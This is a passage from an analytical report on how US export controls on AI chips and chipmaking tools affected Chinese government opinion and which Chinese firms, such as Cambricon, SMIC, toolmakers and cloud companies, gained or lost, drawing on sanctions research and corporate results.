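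Sanctions can strengthen a domestic lobby even if the public is indifferent. Pond (2017), in *Economic Sanctions and Demand for Protection*, tested whether producers who profit from reduced foreign competition under sanctions go on to win protection from their own government. Using several statistical methods, she found that trade sanctions raised the target country's tariffs in both the short and the long run. Lifting sanctions therefore doesn't fully restore trade, because some of the companies that grew under them have become strong enough to keep competitors out.

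Her result is the most direct cross-country support for the idea that chipmakers will resist Nvidia's return, but it is an imperfect guide to chips. Governments that attract sanctions may already be turning away from trade, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. The result also covers only tariffs, and governments can protect industries in other ways. Beijing's restriction on Micron, for example, gave Chinese memory makers customers without changing tariffs.

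### Who holds power when sanctions begin

Jones (2015), in *Societies Under Siege*, argues that sanctions change how much money and power the groups competing to control a state have, and that the political outcome depends on how those groups respond. Jones interviewed former ministers and opposition leaders in South Africa and Myanmar, and for Iraq he used the captured archives of Saddam Hussein's government.

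South Africa is the most useful of his cases because similar measures had opposite effects there. In the 1960s and 1970s, oil and arms embargoes led the apartheid government to promote domestic industry on a huge scale, which brought more groups into the ruling coalition. In the 1980s, those embargoes, together with modest limits on trade and investment, divided the coalition. By then the government faced a mass uprising and was struggling to pay for both repression and welfare. The added cost of evading sanctions made many white political and business leaders fear revolution, and they began to seek a settlement.

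*How Do International Economic Sanctions (Not) Work?*, a policy briefing by Jones (2015), concludes that sanctions generally succeed only where the opposition is already powerful and well organized. In Myanmar, Jones found that sanctions concentrated wealth among people linked to the military government while the opposition weakened. The embargo on Iraq from 1990 devastated the ruling coalition and won concessions on weapons, but Saddam Hussein survived by allying with smugglers, merchants and farmers whom the embargo had enriched, and his opponents were too divided to take advantage.

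Jones chose these cases because policymakers often cite them, so they may not be typical. Still, his South African evidence fits Solingen's expectation that inward-looking coalitions thrive on foreign hostility in the short and medium term. South Africa's coalition lost that advantage when defiance became too expensive for its own members and it split.

A rich state can delay that moment by compensating the losers. *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution* (Davis 2019) models a government that cares more about a favoured group than about everyone else and can move money between them. If each group earns 100, the government gives the favoured group's welfare twice the weight, and no money is lost in transfers, the government sets taxes so that the favoured group ends up with two-thirds of all income. If sanctions then take 30 from that group, the government raises taxes on everyone else, so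 the favoured group loses only 20 and people the sanctions didn't target lose the other 10.

Davis finds that targeted sanctions work better when a state has trouble redistributing money. His example is North Korea, whose government cannot easily tax people who work in informal markets. China's government can subsidize a chipmaker that loses foreign tools, or an AI developer that has to buy worse chips, so controls aimed at a few companies may not split the government's coalition.

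### Replacing imports without new technology

A country can reduce its imports without inventing anything. When the embargo threatened Rhodesia's oil supply, its railways switched from diesel engines back to steam because the country had plenty of coal, according to Galtung. Steam was an older technology, but it worked. In South Africa, the state-owned company SASOL was already making fuel from coal by 1963 and met about a tenth of the country's needs. The embargoes Jones describes therefore expanded a self-sufficiency policy that the state had already begun. Solingen suggests the same happened in China.

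Sanctions usually do too little damage to force a government to abandon a policy. The Kiel Institute's *Effectiveness of sanctions*, which uses global data since 1920, reports that when sanctions covered trade worth 1 percent of a country's GDP, its GDP fell by an average of only 0.3 percentage points over five years. Serious harm required sanctions on trade worth about 10 percent of GDP. These averages probably understate the damage from losing access to a chokepoint technology, because a lithography machine matters far more to a chip factory than its price suggests.

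### The selection problem

Governments that expect sanctions to hurt them badly may give in when sanctions are threatened. Studies that include only imposed sanctions therefore mostly cover governments that had decided they could withstand them. Davis credits the political scientist Irfan Nooruddin with identifying this problem.

Counting only imposed sanctions can overstate how often pressure backfires. Suppose a country threatens 100 governments and 60 give in. The other 40 are sanctioned, and hard-liners grow stronger in 30 of them. Pressure then backfired in 75 percent of the sanctioned countries, but in only 30 percent of all the countries threatened. Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* avoids this problem by defining coercion to include threats as well as imposed sanctions, as long as there is a stated demand.

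Selection also affects which regimes are threatened. Solingen pointed out that inward-looking regimes are both the most frequent targets and the most resistant. Frye adds that the acts that provoke sanctions, such as seizing territory, are often popular at home, so a leader's ratings may rise because of the act rather than the sanctions.

The bias works differently for chip controls. Washington did not make a demand that China could accept or refuse before imposing the October 2022 controls, so more cautious governments had no earlier chance to give in and avoid them. But because China was already building its own chip industry, researchers who compare it with countries that faced no controls will tend to overstate their effect.

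### What applies to chip controls

Success rates in the sanctions literature measure whether the target made a concession, so they are of little use for judging how chip controls affect support for domestic AI. Evidence on whether sanctions rally the public behind its government is also of limited use, because companies and officials buy AI chips, and few ordinary people would notice which chip runs a data centre. Public anger could still make it easier for officials to justify favouring domestic suppliers.

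Pond's argument applies best to export controls because it doesn't depend on whether sanctions win concessions. A Chinese chipmaker gains from Nvidia's absence regardless of what Washington wants from Beijing. Jones's argument also applies, but the relevant opposition here is the companies and officials who would rather buy foreign chips, not a movement trying to overthrow the government.

Denial weakens that opposition's position. *International Economic Sanctions* (2025) lists a credible promise to lift sanctions after compliance among the conditions for success. Such a promise lets people in the target country argue that giving in would bring something back. Frye found that the prospect of relief matters to the public. When he told some Russians that experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions, they rated the United States about a third of a point higher than the baseline group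 did. The October 2022 controls gave Chinese advocates of foreign chips no concession to recommend, though the trades that Washington and Beijing have made since 2025 may have given them one.

CoCom, the committee through which Western countries withheld technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, had a purpose closer to that of the chip controls. But as *Historical Cases and Contemporary Applications* notes, the Soviet economy traded little with the United States to begin with. Few Soviet companies relied on American suppliers, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance built their businesses partly on American chips.

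### Conditions for backfire

Taken together, the research suggests that pressure is more likely to strengthen a self-sufficiency coalition when:

- its members already hold power, and the people who prefer foreign products are weak or divided;
- domestic producers have something to sell that buyers will accept while foreign rivals are shut out;
- the state can afford to compensate the companies that lose;
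- restrictions tighten gradually or leak, which gives the target time to adapt;
- the target can't regain access by making a concession.

It is more likely to weaken the coalition when:

- well-organized groups inside the country lose heavily and can press the government to change course;
- the state is already short of money, so that evading the restrictions competes with spending it can't cut;
- the main suppliers act together, and no domestic producer can fill the gap;
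- the pressure comes from an ally the country can't afford to lose, and a concession would end it.

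## How did American restrictions change opinion inside the Chinese government?

Before 2018, Chinese government agencies disagreed about how far the country should depend on foreign technology. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the People's Liberation Army leaned towards self-reliance for security reasons. The commerce and foreign ministries leaned towards openness because they wanted China to keep benefiting from globalization. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) argues that American actions gave China's leaders a way to end much of this disagreement.

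For most of the 2000s, official policy left room for both outlooks. The government promoted domestic innovation, but it expected Chinese companies to learn from foreign research centres and multinational partners. The 2006 five-year plan contained little about the security risks. In 2017 Miao Wei, the industry minister, was still promoting Made in China 2025, a plan for Chinese firms to win large shares of several advanced industries. In a discussion of Chinese policy texts for CSIS, Kennedy, Wang and Mazzocco say that this plan assumed fairly stable global supply chains.

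No single agency had authority over technology. The ministries of public security, state security and industry all had a role in network security, as did the army and the bureaus for encryption and state secrets. These bodies competed fiercely, and policy often resulted from their fights over authority, so convincing one ministry that foreign technology was dangerous changed little.

Tan and colleagues think this kind of deadlock can be broken by a "knowledge shock", an unexpected event that reveals something new about the risks or benefits of relying on foreign technology. It works much like a shared warning, except that leaders also use it to align the agencies behind one policy. Some officials may change their minds while others only lose influence, and Tan and colleagues accept that outsiders usually can't tell which has happened. If Washington relaxes its controls, officials who had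 changed their minds would probably still want domestic chips, but those who had only lost influence might start arguing for imports again.

### The Snowden disclosures and the ZTE ban

Tan and colleagues study two shocks, only one of which was a trade restriction. The other began in June 2013, when the *Guardian* started publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed how American technology and telecoms companies helped the US government spy on other countries. The next month, a writer in the Chinese finance ministry's procurement newspaper urged China to free itself from foreign companies' influence by backing domestic network and software firms. In April 2014 a writer in the *Study Times*, which the Central Party School publishes mainly for party officials, argued that the Chinese could not always be "tenants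 in cyberspace".

The ZTE ban of April 2018 cut the company off from American chips and threatened its survival, even though it was partly state-owned and one of the world's five largest phone makers. A commentary in the science ministry's *Science and Technology Daily* compared relying on foreigners for core technology to "begging for alms". After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, a writer in an economics newspaper attacked the older view, close to the one Hu Qili had defended in 2000, that a country in a globalized world needn't master every key technology.

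Snowden's documents made officials fear that foreign equipment could be used for spying, which is a reason to keep it out of sensitive networks. The ZTE ban also made them fear that foreign supplies could stop, which is a reason to make substitutes even for equipment that everyone trusts. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, the ZTE ban, the Huawei listing and the 2020 extension of the foreign direct product rule "made the warning tangible" by showing that commercial success didn't protect a company whose supply chain depended on American technology.

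Tan and colleagues also have evidence that the restrictions surprised Beijing. China had either no laws on export controls and foreign sanctions or laws that had changed little since the 1990s. In 2020 and 2021 it adopted a new export control law, a counter-sanctions law and two counter-sanctions regulations. Officials had proposed some of these two weeks after the Huawei listing. If Beijing had expected the restrictions, it would probably have prepared these measures earlier.

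### What the newspapers printed

To measure the change, Tan and colleagues collected 482,220 articles that Chinese newspapers published between January 2005 and December 2021. They searched a database of more than 650 newspapers for articles whose titles contained the Chinese words for "innovation", "science and technology" or "technology". They kept only newspapers that the database covered throughout the period, and dropped articles that mentioned Covid-19 or vaccines. A research assistant read science and technology coverage in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and picked out notable terms. The team grouped the terms by theme and tracked how common each theme was each month.

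| Theme | Terms counted | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Technology security | "information security", "network security", "data sovereignty" | Jumped after June 2013 and stayed higher |
| Decoupling | "chokepoint", "self-reliance", "indigenous research", "technological independence and strengthening" | Began rising in April 2018, with another spike in May 2019 |
| Central coordination | "whole-of-nation system" | Surged from mid-2018 |
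| Openness | "international cooperation", "external liberalization" | Levelled off and declined from 2018 |

The language also spread to newspapers that had rarely used it. Before the Snowden leaks, security newspapers wrote more about technology security than general, economic or technical papers did. Afterwards, all of them wrote about it more. Before 2018, only the security newspapers showed much concern about decoupling, and even they wrote about it sporadically. The *Science and Technology Daily* had written far more about international cooperation than about decoupling, but after the ZTE ban the balance shifted, and in some months decoupling got more coverage.

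Word counts partly reflect news events, since a journalist can hardly explain the ZTE ban without mentioning dependence on American chips. But language about that dependence kept spreading after Washington lifted the ban in July 2018, as the shared-warning argument predicts. The test is weak, because the Huawei listing came ten months later and editors never had a long quiet period to drop the subject.

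The bigger difficulty is that the party-state controls these newspapers. Tan and colleagues chose them because they show what the leadership wants officials and the public to hear. But if the leadership orders editors to promote self-reliance, the phrase will spread through every kind of newspaper whether or not anyone has changed their mind. The study is therefore good evidence that leaders coordinated a new position, but weak evidence of what officials privately believed. Because it compares newspapers by subject, it also doesn't show whether the commerce and foreign ministries moved as far as everyone else.

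### New laws and central bodies

Tan and colleagues counted terms in documents from the party's Central Committee, the national legislature and the State Council, China's cabinet. Mentions of "network security" rose after the Snowden disclosures, and "chokepoint" and "whole-of-nation system" became more common from 2018. Changes in law and organisation are harder to dismiss as rhetoric than changes in wording.

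By the end of 2021 these documents applied the idea of chokepoints to seeds, farm machinery and deep-sea exploration as well as chips. The warning may have made officials look for weaknesses everywhere. Some may also have learned that the word attracted money, because the legislature's 2021 budget resolution asked for funds for chokepoint technologies. An official who used the word to get funding would still have joined the self-sufficiency coalition, whether or not he thought the United States was reliable.

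China's leaders also created new bodies to overrule the competing agencies:

- In February 2014 they announced a leading group on network security and informatization, with Xi Jinping in the chair. An industry ministry official later linked its creation to the Snowden disclosures, and Xi himself had cited American surveillance programmes in a speech in August 2013. A network security law followed in 2016.
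- In spring 2023 they created a Central Committee commission to oversee science and technology, and narrowed the science ministry's job mainly to coordination. The State Council justified the reorganisation partly by "external containment and suppression".

According to Anadolu Agency's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the 2023 commission ranks above the ministries, and the party has not published the commission's budget or plans. The commission began work within months of the October 2022 controls on AI chips, but the State Council's wording suggests a response to American pressure in general. These changes reduced ministry officials' power to obstruct the new policy, whether or not they agreed with it.

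Foreign pressure may also have been a convenient argument for changes that Xi wanted anyway, much as Rowe found in Rhodesia.

### Xi Jinping and the balance of power

Xi became party leader in November 2012, seven months before the Snowden disclosures, so his preferences might explain the turn towards security. Tan and colleagues reply that newspaper coverage did not change when he took office. In March 2013 Xi told a science meeting that China should expand technological exchanges with foreigners, and his early speeches on technology mentioned neither information security nor network security. He took up both subjects that August, while the leaks were still coming out.

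Seven months is too short to settle the matter. A new leader may need longer to change what newspapers print, and Xi's early speeches already called for domestic innovation and control of core technologies. The timing is more persuasive for 2018, when Xi had been in power for more than five years. But another change came that March, a month before the ZTE ban, when the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. The best evidence for the ban's effect is that articles published in April named ZTE when they called for self-reliance.

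Other sources date the change earlier. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* that China's leaders began putting political control and risk management ahead of rapid growth around the end of the 2000s, after the global financial crisis made them more anxious about threats at home and abroad. In their account, the party's growing control over companies alarmed other governments, which then restricted Chinese firms. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) dates the chip industry's push for self-reliance to geopolitical incidents in 1999, the year American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, and says the push accelerated from 2018.

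These accounts conflict with Tan and colleagues' less than they seem to. Pearson and colleagues explain why the party wanted more control over companies, a broader question than whether it wanted to replace American chips. Tan and colleagues accept that the 1999 bombing affected Chinese strategy and that Xi's talk of national rejuvenation shaped how officials understood the later shocks. According to another China Leadership Monitor article, the government was already focused on economic self-reliance before the trade war, and rising tensions in 2017 strengthened its resolve.

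A second rival explanation is that China turned inward because it had become strong enough to do so. Tan and colleagues answer that the balance of power changes slowly, while newspaper coverage changed within a month. The 2018 articles also express alarm at how much China still lacked, which would be surprising if new strength had driven the change. China's growing power could still have affected its politics indirectly, by making Washington more willing to impose restrictions.

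The ZTE ban probably changed official opinion, but it strengthened and spread an existing policy. China had adopted its 2030 goal for the chip industry in 2014, four years before the ban and a year after the Snowden leaks. The ban brought in agencies and newspapers that had treated self-reliance mainly as a security concern, and gave them a more urgent reason to support it. Newspaper counts can't show how far policy would have moved without any controls.

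### Arguments for openness since the ZTE ban

The study stops ten months before the October 2022 controls, so it can't show how officials reacted to losing the best AI chips. Later evidence, mostly commentary and reports by unnamed sources, suggests that the case for foreign technology weakened but survived.

Scholars questioned the emphasis on technological self-reliance most openly. After the ZTE and Huawei restrictions, academics at Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies urged China to stop stressing "national industry" and "indigenous innovation", and to make sure its companies obeyed foreign laws (Zhou, *China should drop nationalistic approach to manage tech war risk with US*). In early 2022 the same institute compared China and the United States in information technology, AI and aerospace, and concluded that China would lose more from decoupling. Its report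 called for continued academic exchange and technology cooperation (Asia Times, 2022). The institute withdrew the report within a week, after media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States had covered it. Nobody has publicly explained the withdrawal, but other scholars could easily have taken it as a warning.

Some advocates of openness kept arguing for it. Mei Yonghong of the genomics company BGI called opening up "the only viable path" for Chinese science and technology, according to a translation in the newsletter Pekingnology, *BGI's Mei Yonghong*. He compared a closed research system to an isolated physical system that drifts into disorder. Premier Li Keqiang had also promised foreign investors more openness at a conference in July 2019, without mentioning self-reliance, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *A Long March to High-Tech Self-Reliance Would Hold Back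 China*. Li was courting investors, though, so the speech is weak evidence of what he argued for in private.

The argument over Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025 shows more clearly how the debate had narrowed. After the Trump administration agreed to allow sales, the planning commission and the industry ministry reportedly called in Alibaba and other companies to ask how many they needed. *To Buy or Not to Buy*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article, reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, purchases must not undermine long-term self-sufficiency and would serve only to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training AI models. Both sides could accept foreign chips on those terms, so they disagreed only about how many to buy and for how long.

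The foreign ministry's response was warmer than anything the planners reportedly said. Asked about the H200, its spokesman praised "mutually beneficial cooperation", which Geopolitechs read as a positive signal. The commerce ministry had been harsher earlier that year about the weaker H20, condemning American "suppression and containment", but it was objecting to restrictions and asking Washington to remove more of them. Both ministries were still publicly asking for trade, as their old outlook would suggest, though statements meant for Washington are poor evidence of what they recommended in Beijing.

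Official media printed arguments on both sides. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a review of Chinese commentary on the H200, found that state and financial newspapers openly admitted that China lacked enough advanced computing power for training. The same press gave four reasons for caution:

- Washington could withdraw its permission, as it had when it halted H20 sales without warning in April 2025.
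- Imports could take customers from Chinese chipmakers just as they needed orders and experience.
- Nvidia's chips might contain hidden means of surveillance or remote shutdown, which Nvidia denied.
- Developers who built their models on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would find it expensive to switch to Chinese chips later.

Wang and Delach conclude that much of the most authoritative commentary treated renewed dependence on American chips as the main danger, although officials had not ruled out buying them. Most officials had already heard this warning, but when the United States offered the H20 and then withdrew it, seven years after the ZTE case, it gave opponents of imports a new example. Even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator who called the H200 offer an American ploy to keep China dependent, accepted that limited purchases might help if they served China's own technological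 plans.

The security agencies aren't united against foreign chips either. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, which does the daily work of the body that Xi set up in 2014, told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to cancel orders for an Nvidia chip, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Meanwhile the Ministry of State Security was running a group that helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced foreign chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), which also draws on the *New York Times*. An official can want China to make its own chips and still want Nvidia's in the meantime. A brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that Beijing increasingly values foreign scientific cooperation for what it adds to China's own capabilities, and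 that Western commentators are wrong to treat self-reliance and openness as opposites.

Official claims that the controls have backfired also need careful reading. In November 2026, the state-run Global Times published *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, which quoted experts who said the pressure could speed the shift to domestic chips. Chinese officials may well believe this, but they would have a reason to say it even if they didn't, because it might persuade Washington to relax the controls.

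## Which Chinese companies gained from the controls, and which lost?

Chinese phone makers, cloud companies and chip factories were at odds with their domestic suppliers long before Washington intervened. These buyers wanted the best products, wherever they came from, because their foreign competitors had them. Domestic suppliers needed time to improve and wanted the buyers to accept worse products for a few years. American Affairs' *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*, which surveyed the industry in early 2021, predicted that most Chinese firms with global ambitions would still prefer the best foreign technology even as Beijing promoted domestic products. Chinese suppliers then met only about 10 percent of the country's demand for chips.

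Wei Shaojun, a professor who advised the government's leading group on chips, sided with the buyers on this point. At an industry conference in late 2020, months after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, he warned that the idea of "All Made in China" was "getting too hot". Wei wanted a stronger Chinese chip industry, but he didn't think China could rebuild at home a supply chain that no country had built alone. The controls have since kept Chinese companies from buying many of the best foreign products, so fewer of them now have a reason to agree with him.

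### Chip designers

Chinese designers of AI chips gained most directly, because the controls kept out their strongest competitor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the ban. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia and Huawei at about 40 percent each in 2025, and predicted that in 2026 Nvidia would fall to about 8 percent and Huawei would rise to about 50. Some of that gain came from Beijing's own policy, since Chinese officials were already steering buyers towards domestic chips by the time Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200.

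Huawei doesn't publish separate accounts for its chips, but Cambricon, a Beijing company that specialises in AI chips, publishes its results. In the third quarter of 2026 it made a record net profit of $210 million on record revenue of $530 million, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Its revenue had doubled in a year. Protection from foreign competition seems to explain part of this 40 percent profit margin, but some of it must come from the worldwide rush to buy AI chips, because Nvidia earns very high profits without protection.

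Cambricon has also bet heavily on Nvidia's continued absence, and few companies would lose more if Nvidia returned. By the end of September it held 11.7 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year (郑 2026, *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*, in the business news service Yicai). It aims for at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over the three years to 2028, which would require sales of about 43 billion yuan a year in 2027 and 2028, roughly three times its current pace.

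Smaller chip designers have grown too. MetaX expected a profit of 587 to 717 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026, after losing 346 million in the same months of 2025, according to the securities newspaper 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). Hygon's revenue rose 58 percent to 15 billion yuan.

Chip designers don't keep all the extra money buyers pay. Huawei's Ascend 950PR card sold for about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 80,000 by September, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei also raised the indicated price of its more advanced 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months. People familiar with the pricing blamed the cost of high-bandwidth memory. Since Washington tightened its controls on this memory in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought it on the grey market,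 typically for several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

The ban on Nvidia's chips lets Huawei charge more, but because of the ban on memory, some of that extra money goes to grey-market traders. The effective-protection formula predicts this result when controls cover both a product and its inputs. Cambricon told investors in October that its margins were still high and stable, though its large inventory may only have delayed a decline.

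### Chip factories and memory makers

SMIC lost access to the best chipmaking machines but gained customers. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 33.9 percent from a year earlier to $3.19 billion, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 22.0 to 29.9 percent, according to 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). Its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity. Chinese customers accounted for 90.8 percent of its sales, Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* for the state-run Global Times.

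SMIC's growth is weaker evidence for the effect of the AI controls than it looks. Consumer electronics accounted for 40.6 percent of its wafer revenue, and industrial and car chips for another 19.3 percent. Zhao Haijun, its co-chief executive, said that AI-related orders had grown faster than he expected, but the examples he gave were controllers, specialty memory and power management chips, which Washington has mostly not restricted. Some Chinese companies may have ordered these at home because they feared another ban, but the AI boom would have brought SMIC some of the business even without the controls.

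The company's accounts also help explain why the tool bans haven't hurt its profits yet. About 42 percent of its production costs were depreciation and amortisation, largely on plant and machines it already owns, and a ban on new tools doesn't change those charges.

The controls have hurt SMIC in advanced chipmaking. In 2017 it contracted to buy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the most advanced kind, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked ASML from shipping it. In September 2026 Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said that China still relied on older deep ultraviolet machines while it developed its own EUV equipment, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. He said the country's advanced factories could not keep up with demand, and that Huawei had to divide their output between phones and AI chips. Even if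 SMIC sells everything it makes, it may still be smaller than it would have been with EUV machines.

The memory maker ChangXin has grown much faster. Its revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than seven times the figure a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). The Global Times attributed this partly to American controls. ChangXin's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, instead credited increased production and higher prices caused by a memory shortage since 2025. ChangXin probably supports self-sufficiency without owing its profits to the controls.

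### Toolmakers

Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had little chance of selling to the best Chinese factories. In 2019 Naura had about 1 percent of the market for etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon, and AMEC had less, according to American Affairs. American companies held 70 or 80 percent of the market in most categories where Naura and AMEC competed. Factories and foreign toolmakers had developed manufacturing processes together over several generations of chips, and a newcomer couldn't gain the same knowledge without first winning an order.

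The tool bans gave newcomers those orders. In the first half of 2026, nine of China's ten listed toolmakers raised their revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 percent (Hsiao 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Gross margins mostly didn't rise with sales, and the two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment. Naura's revenue grew 25 percent, but research spending and thinner margins squeezed its profit (Li 2026, *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*).

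So toolmakers have gained customers and experience but little extra profit from being shielded from foreign competition. One likely reason is that they sell to a few large factories, which can make them bid against each other. Low margins may make toolmakers more eager for protection than chip designers are, since they have less money to survive on if Applied Materials returns. Triolo, a consultant on China and a critic of the controls, says that the leading Chinese toolmakers now also compete with American firms outside China. His *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* attributes this to the controls and the Chinese investment that followed them. Toolmakers that win foreign customers will also gain an interest in open markets, which could eventually lead them to oppose a closed market at home.

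### Investors

Investors now have a stake in this growth. Regulators opened the STAR Market, a Shanghai stock board for technology companies, in mid-2019 at Xi Jinping's direction. SMIC raised nearly $8 billion there in July 2020, two months after the US government stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. By then, more than forty chip companies had listed on the board or applied to, according to American Affairs.

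Those holdings have become very large. In November 2026 SMIC was worth 956.6 billion yuan (about $143 billion), and about 277,000 accounts held its shares, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026). Other investors, who own parts of SMIC's subsidiaries, received about a third of the company's profit in the third quarter. Cambricon was worth 586.2 billion yuan in October, more than a hundred times its annualized profit for the first nine months. Investors pay that much only if they expect profits to grow enormously, so they could lose a lot if Nvidia were let back into China.

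Share ownership is weak evidence of political support. Several of Cambricon's largest shareholders are index funds, which buy the shares automatically. Investors who trade through Hong Kong cut their holding from 22.0 million to 20.0 million shares during the third quarter. Cambricon's share price fell 37 percent between its peak in late June and October 23, despite record profits. Founders and state funds are the most likely to lobby for protection, because they can't easily sell and have access to officials.

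Stock listings also drew money into bad projects. In October 2020 the planning commission complained that companies had "blindly entered into projects". At about the same time HSMC, a large factory venture in Wuhan, collapsed, and some investors lost money.

### Cloud companies that design their own chips

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent want cheap, powerful chips for their data centres, and the controls made those chips more expensive and their supply uncertain. But the three companies also design chips, so they are possible suppliers as well as buyers. The ban can't have been their original motive for designing them, because American Affairs listed all three as potential major makers of AI processors in an early 2021 article, more than a year before Washington restricted AI chip exports to the whole country.

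The controls made the chip projects of China's technology giants more valuable. Cao (2026) explains in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry* that these companies are pursuing application-specific chips, which do a narrow set of calculations efficiently, over the general-purpose graphics processors that Nvidia dominates. A cloud company knows which calculations its models need, so it can design a chip for only those. It also doesn't have to persuade outside customers to rewrite their software. Software was one of Alibaba's and Baidu's main weaknesses against American chipmakers in 2021.

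Designing its own chips also helps a cloud company avoid relying on Huawei, whose cloud business competes with Alibaba's and Tencent's. If Huawei is the only large supplier, its rivals depend on it for chips in a shortage. But a cloud company that can't order from TSMC still has to compete with Huawei for China's scarce advanced manufacturing capacity and for high-bandwidth memory. It therefore benefits from state support for chipmaking, but a rule forcing it to buy Huawei's Ascend chips would help a competitor.

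ByteDance is buying chips from three Chinese suppliers during a shortage. Reuters reports that Huawei is the largest, followed by Cambricon and the smaller Iluvatar CoreX. Iluvatar doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors in 2026 and gave up chips it had set aside for its own use. Because ByteDance spreads its orders, no single supplier is likely to gain control over it, but its engineers have to make their software work on three kinds of chip.

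### Model developers and open weights

Model developers had the most to lose from a chip ban and little to gain, since Washington wasn't keeping any foreign model out of China. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. Developers limited to weaker chips look for ways to get more from each one. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after October 2022 Chinese AI research shifted towards techniques that need less computing power, including compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by retraining only a small part.

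Chinese developers also turned to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba released more than 100 in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, moved from a mix of open and closed releases towards open ones.

A shortage of chips gives a developer several reasons to release its model's weights. Training uses a great deal of computing power once, but answering users' questions requires additional computing power every day. If the weights are public, customers can run the model on their own hardware, and outsiders can improve it. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions retrained by other developers matched or beat the official open-weight models in every size class. But the developer gives away something it could have sold, so openness suits a company trying to win users more than one that already has paying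 customers.

To test whether American policy pushed developers this way, Jin and colleagues counted forks on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to work on it. Around major US policy events, the average language-model project associated with China gained an extra 0.143 forks a week, compared with 0.012 for the average American project. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited computing power.

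The comparison with American projects rules out a general surge of interest that affected both countries equally, but not causes specific to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls and never officially offered it in China, so Chinese programmers had a reason to build on open models regardless of the chip controls. Both governments had also promoted open-source AI before the controls escalated. Jin and colleagues describe their results as an association, and the controls probably sped up a change already under way.

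American AI companies added restrictions of their own. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers' access to its models through its API in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned by Chinese groups. Export controls required neither step, but Chinese companies that had built products on American models learned, as ZTE had, that an American supplier could cut them off. Open weights protect well against that risk, because nobody can recall a model that a company has already downloaded. This is also true of American open models, which Chinese developers use extensively. These bans give Chinese model companies some customers who would have preferred ChatGPT or Claude, but the bans came too late to explain the turn to open weights, which was well under way by 2024.

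### Buyers who would rather have Nvidia

Chinese executives rarely criticise domestic chips in public, so most evidence of dissent comes from what companies do. Several recent smuggling cases show that some buyers will break the law and pay extra for Nvidia's chips. This doesn't prove that they dislike Huawei's Ascend chips. Demand for AI chips in China exceeds the total supply, so some buyers may turn to smugglers because they can't get Ascend chips.

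DeepSeek made the best-known attempt to switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips, and it went badly. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that it returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers on site. It kept Ascend chips for inference, the work of running a finished model. Training is harder to switch to new chips because thousands of them must exchange data for weeks without failing.

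More than a year later, buyers were still waiting for a Huawei chip suited to that job. Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in autumn 2026 that the 950DT, built mainly for training, was still in tests and would not ship in volume until the end of the year or early 2027. The 950PR, mainly for inference, was on sale in small quantities. Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China by Huawei's own count, though he gave no figures, and that supply fell far short of demand. He urged Huawei's suppliers to "produce more". In September Huawei also moved up its schedule, with the training version of its next chip due three quarters early (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Releasing new designs sooner won't shorten the wait unless the factories can make more of them.

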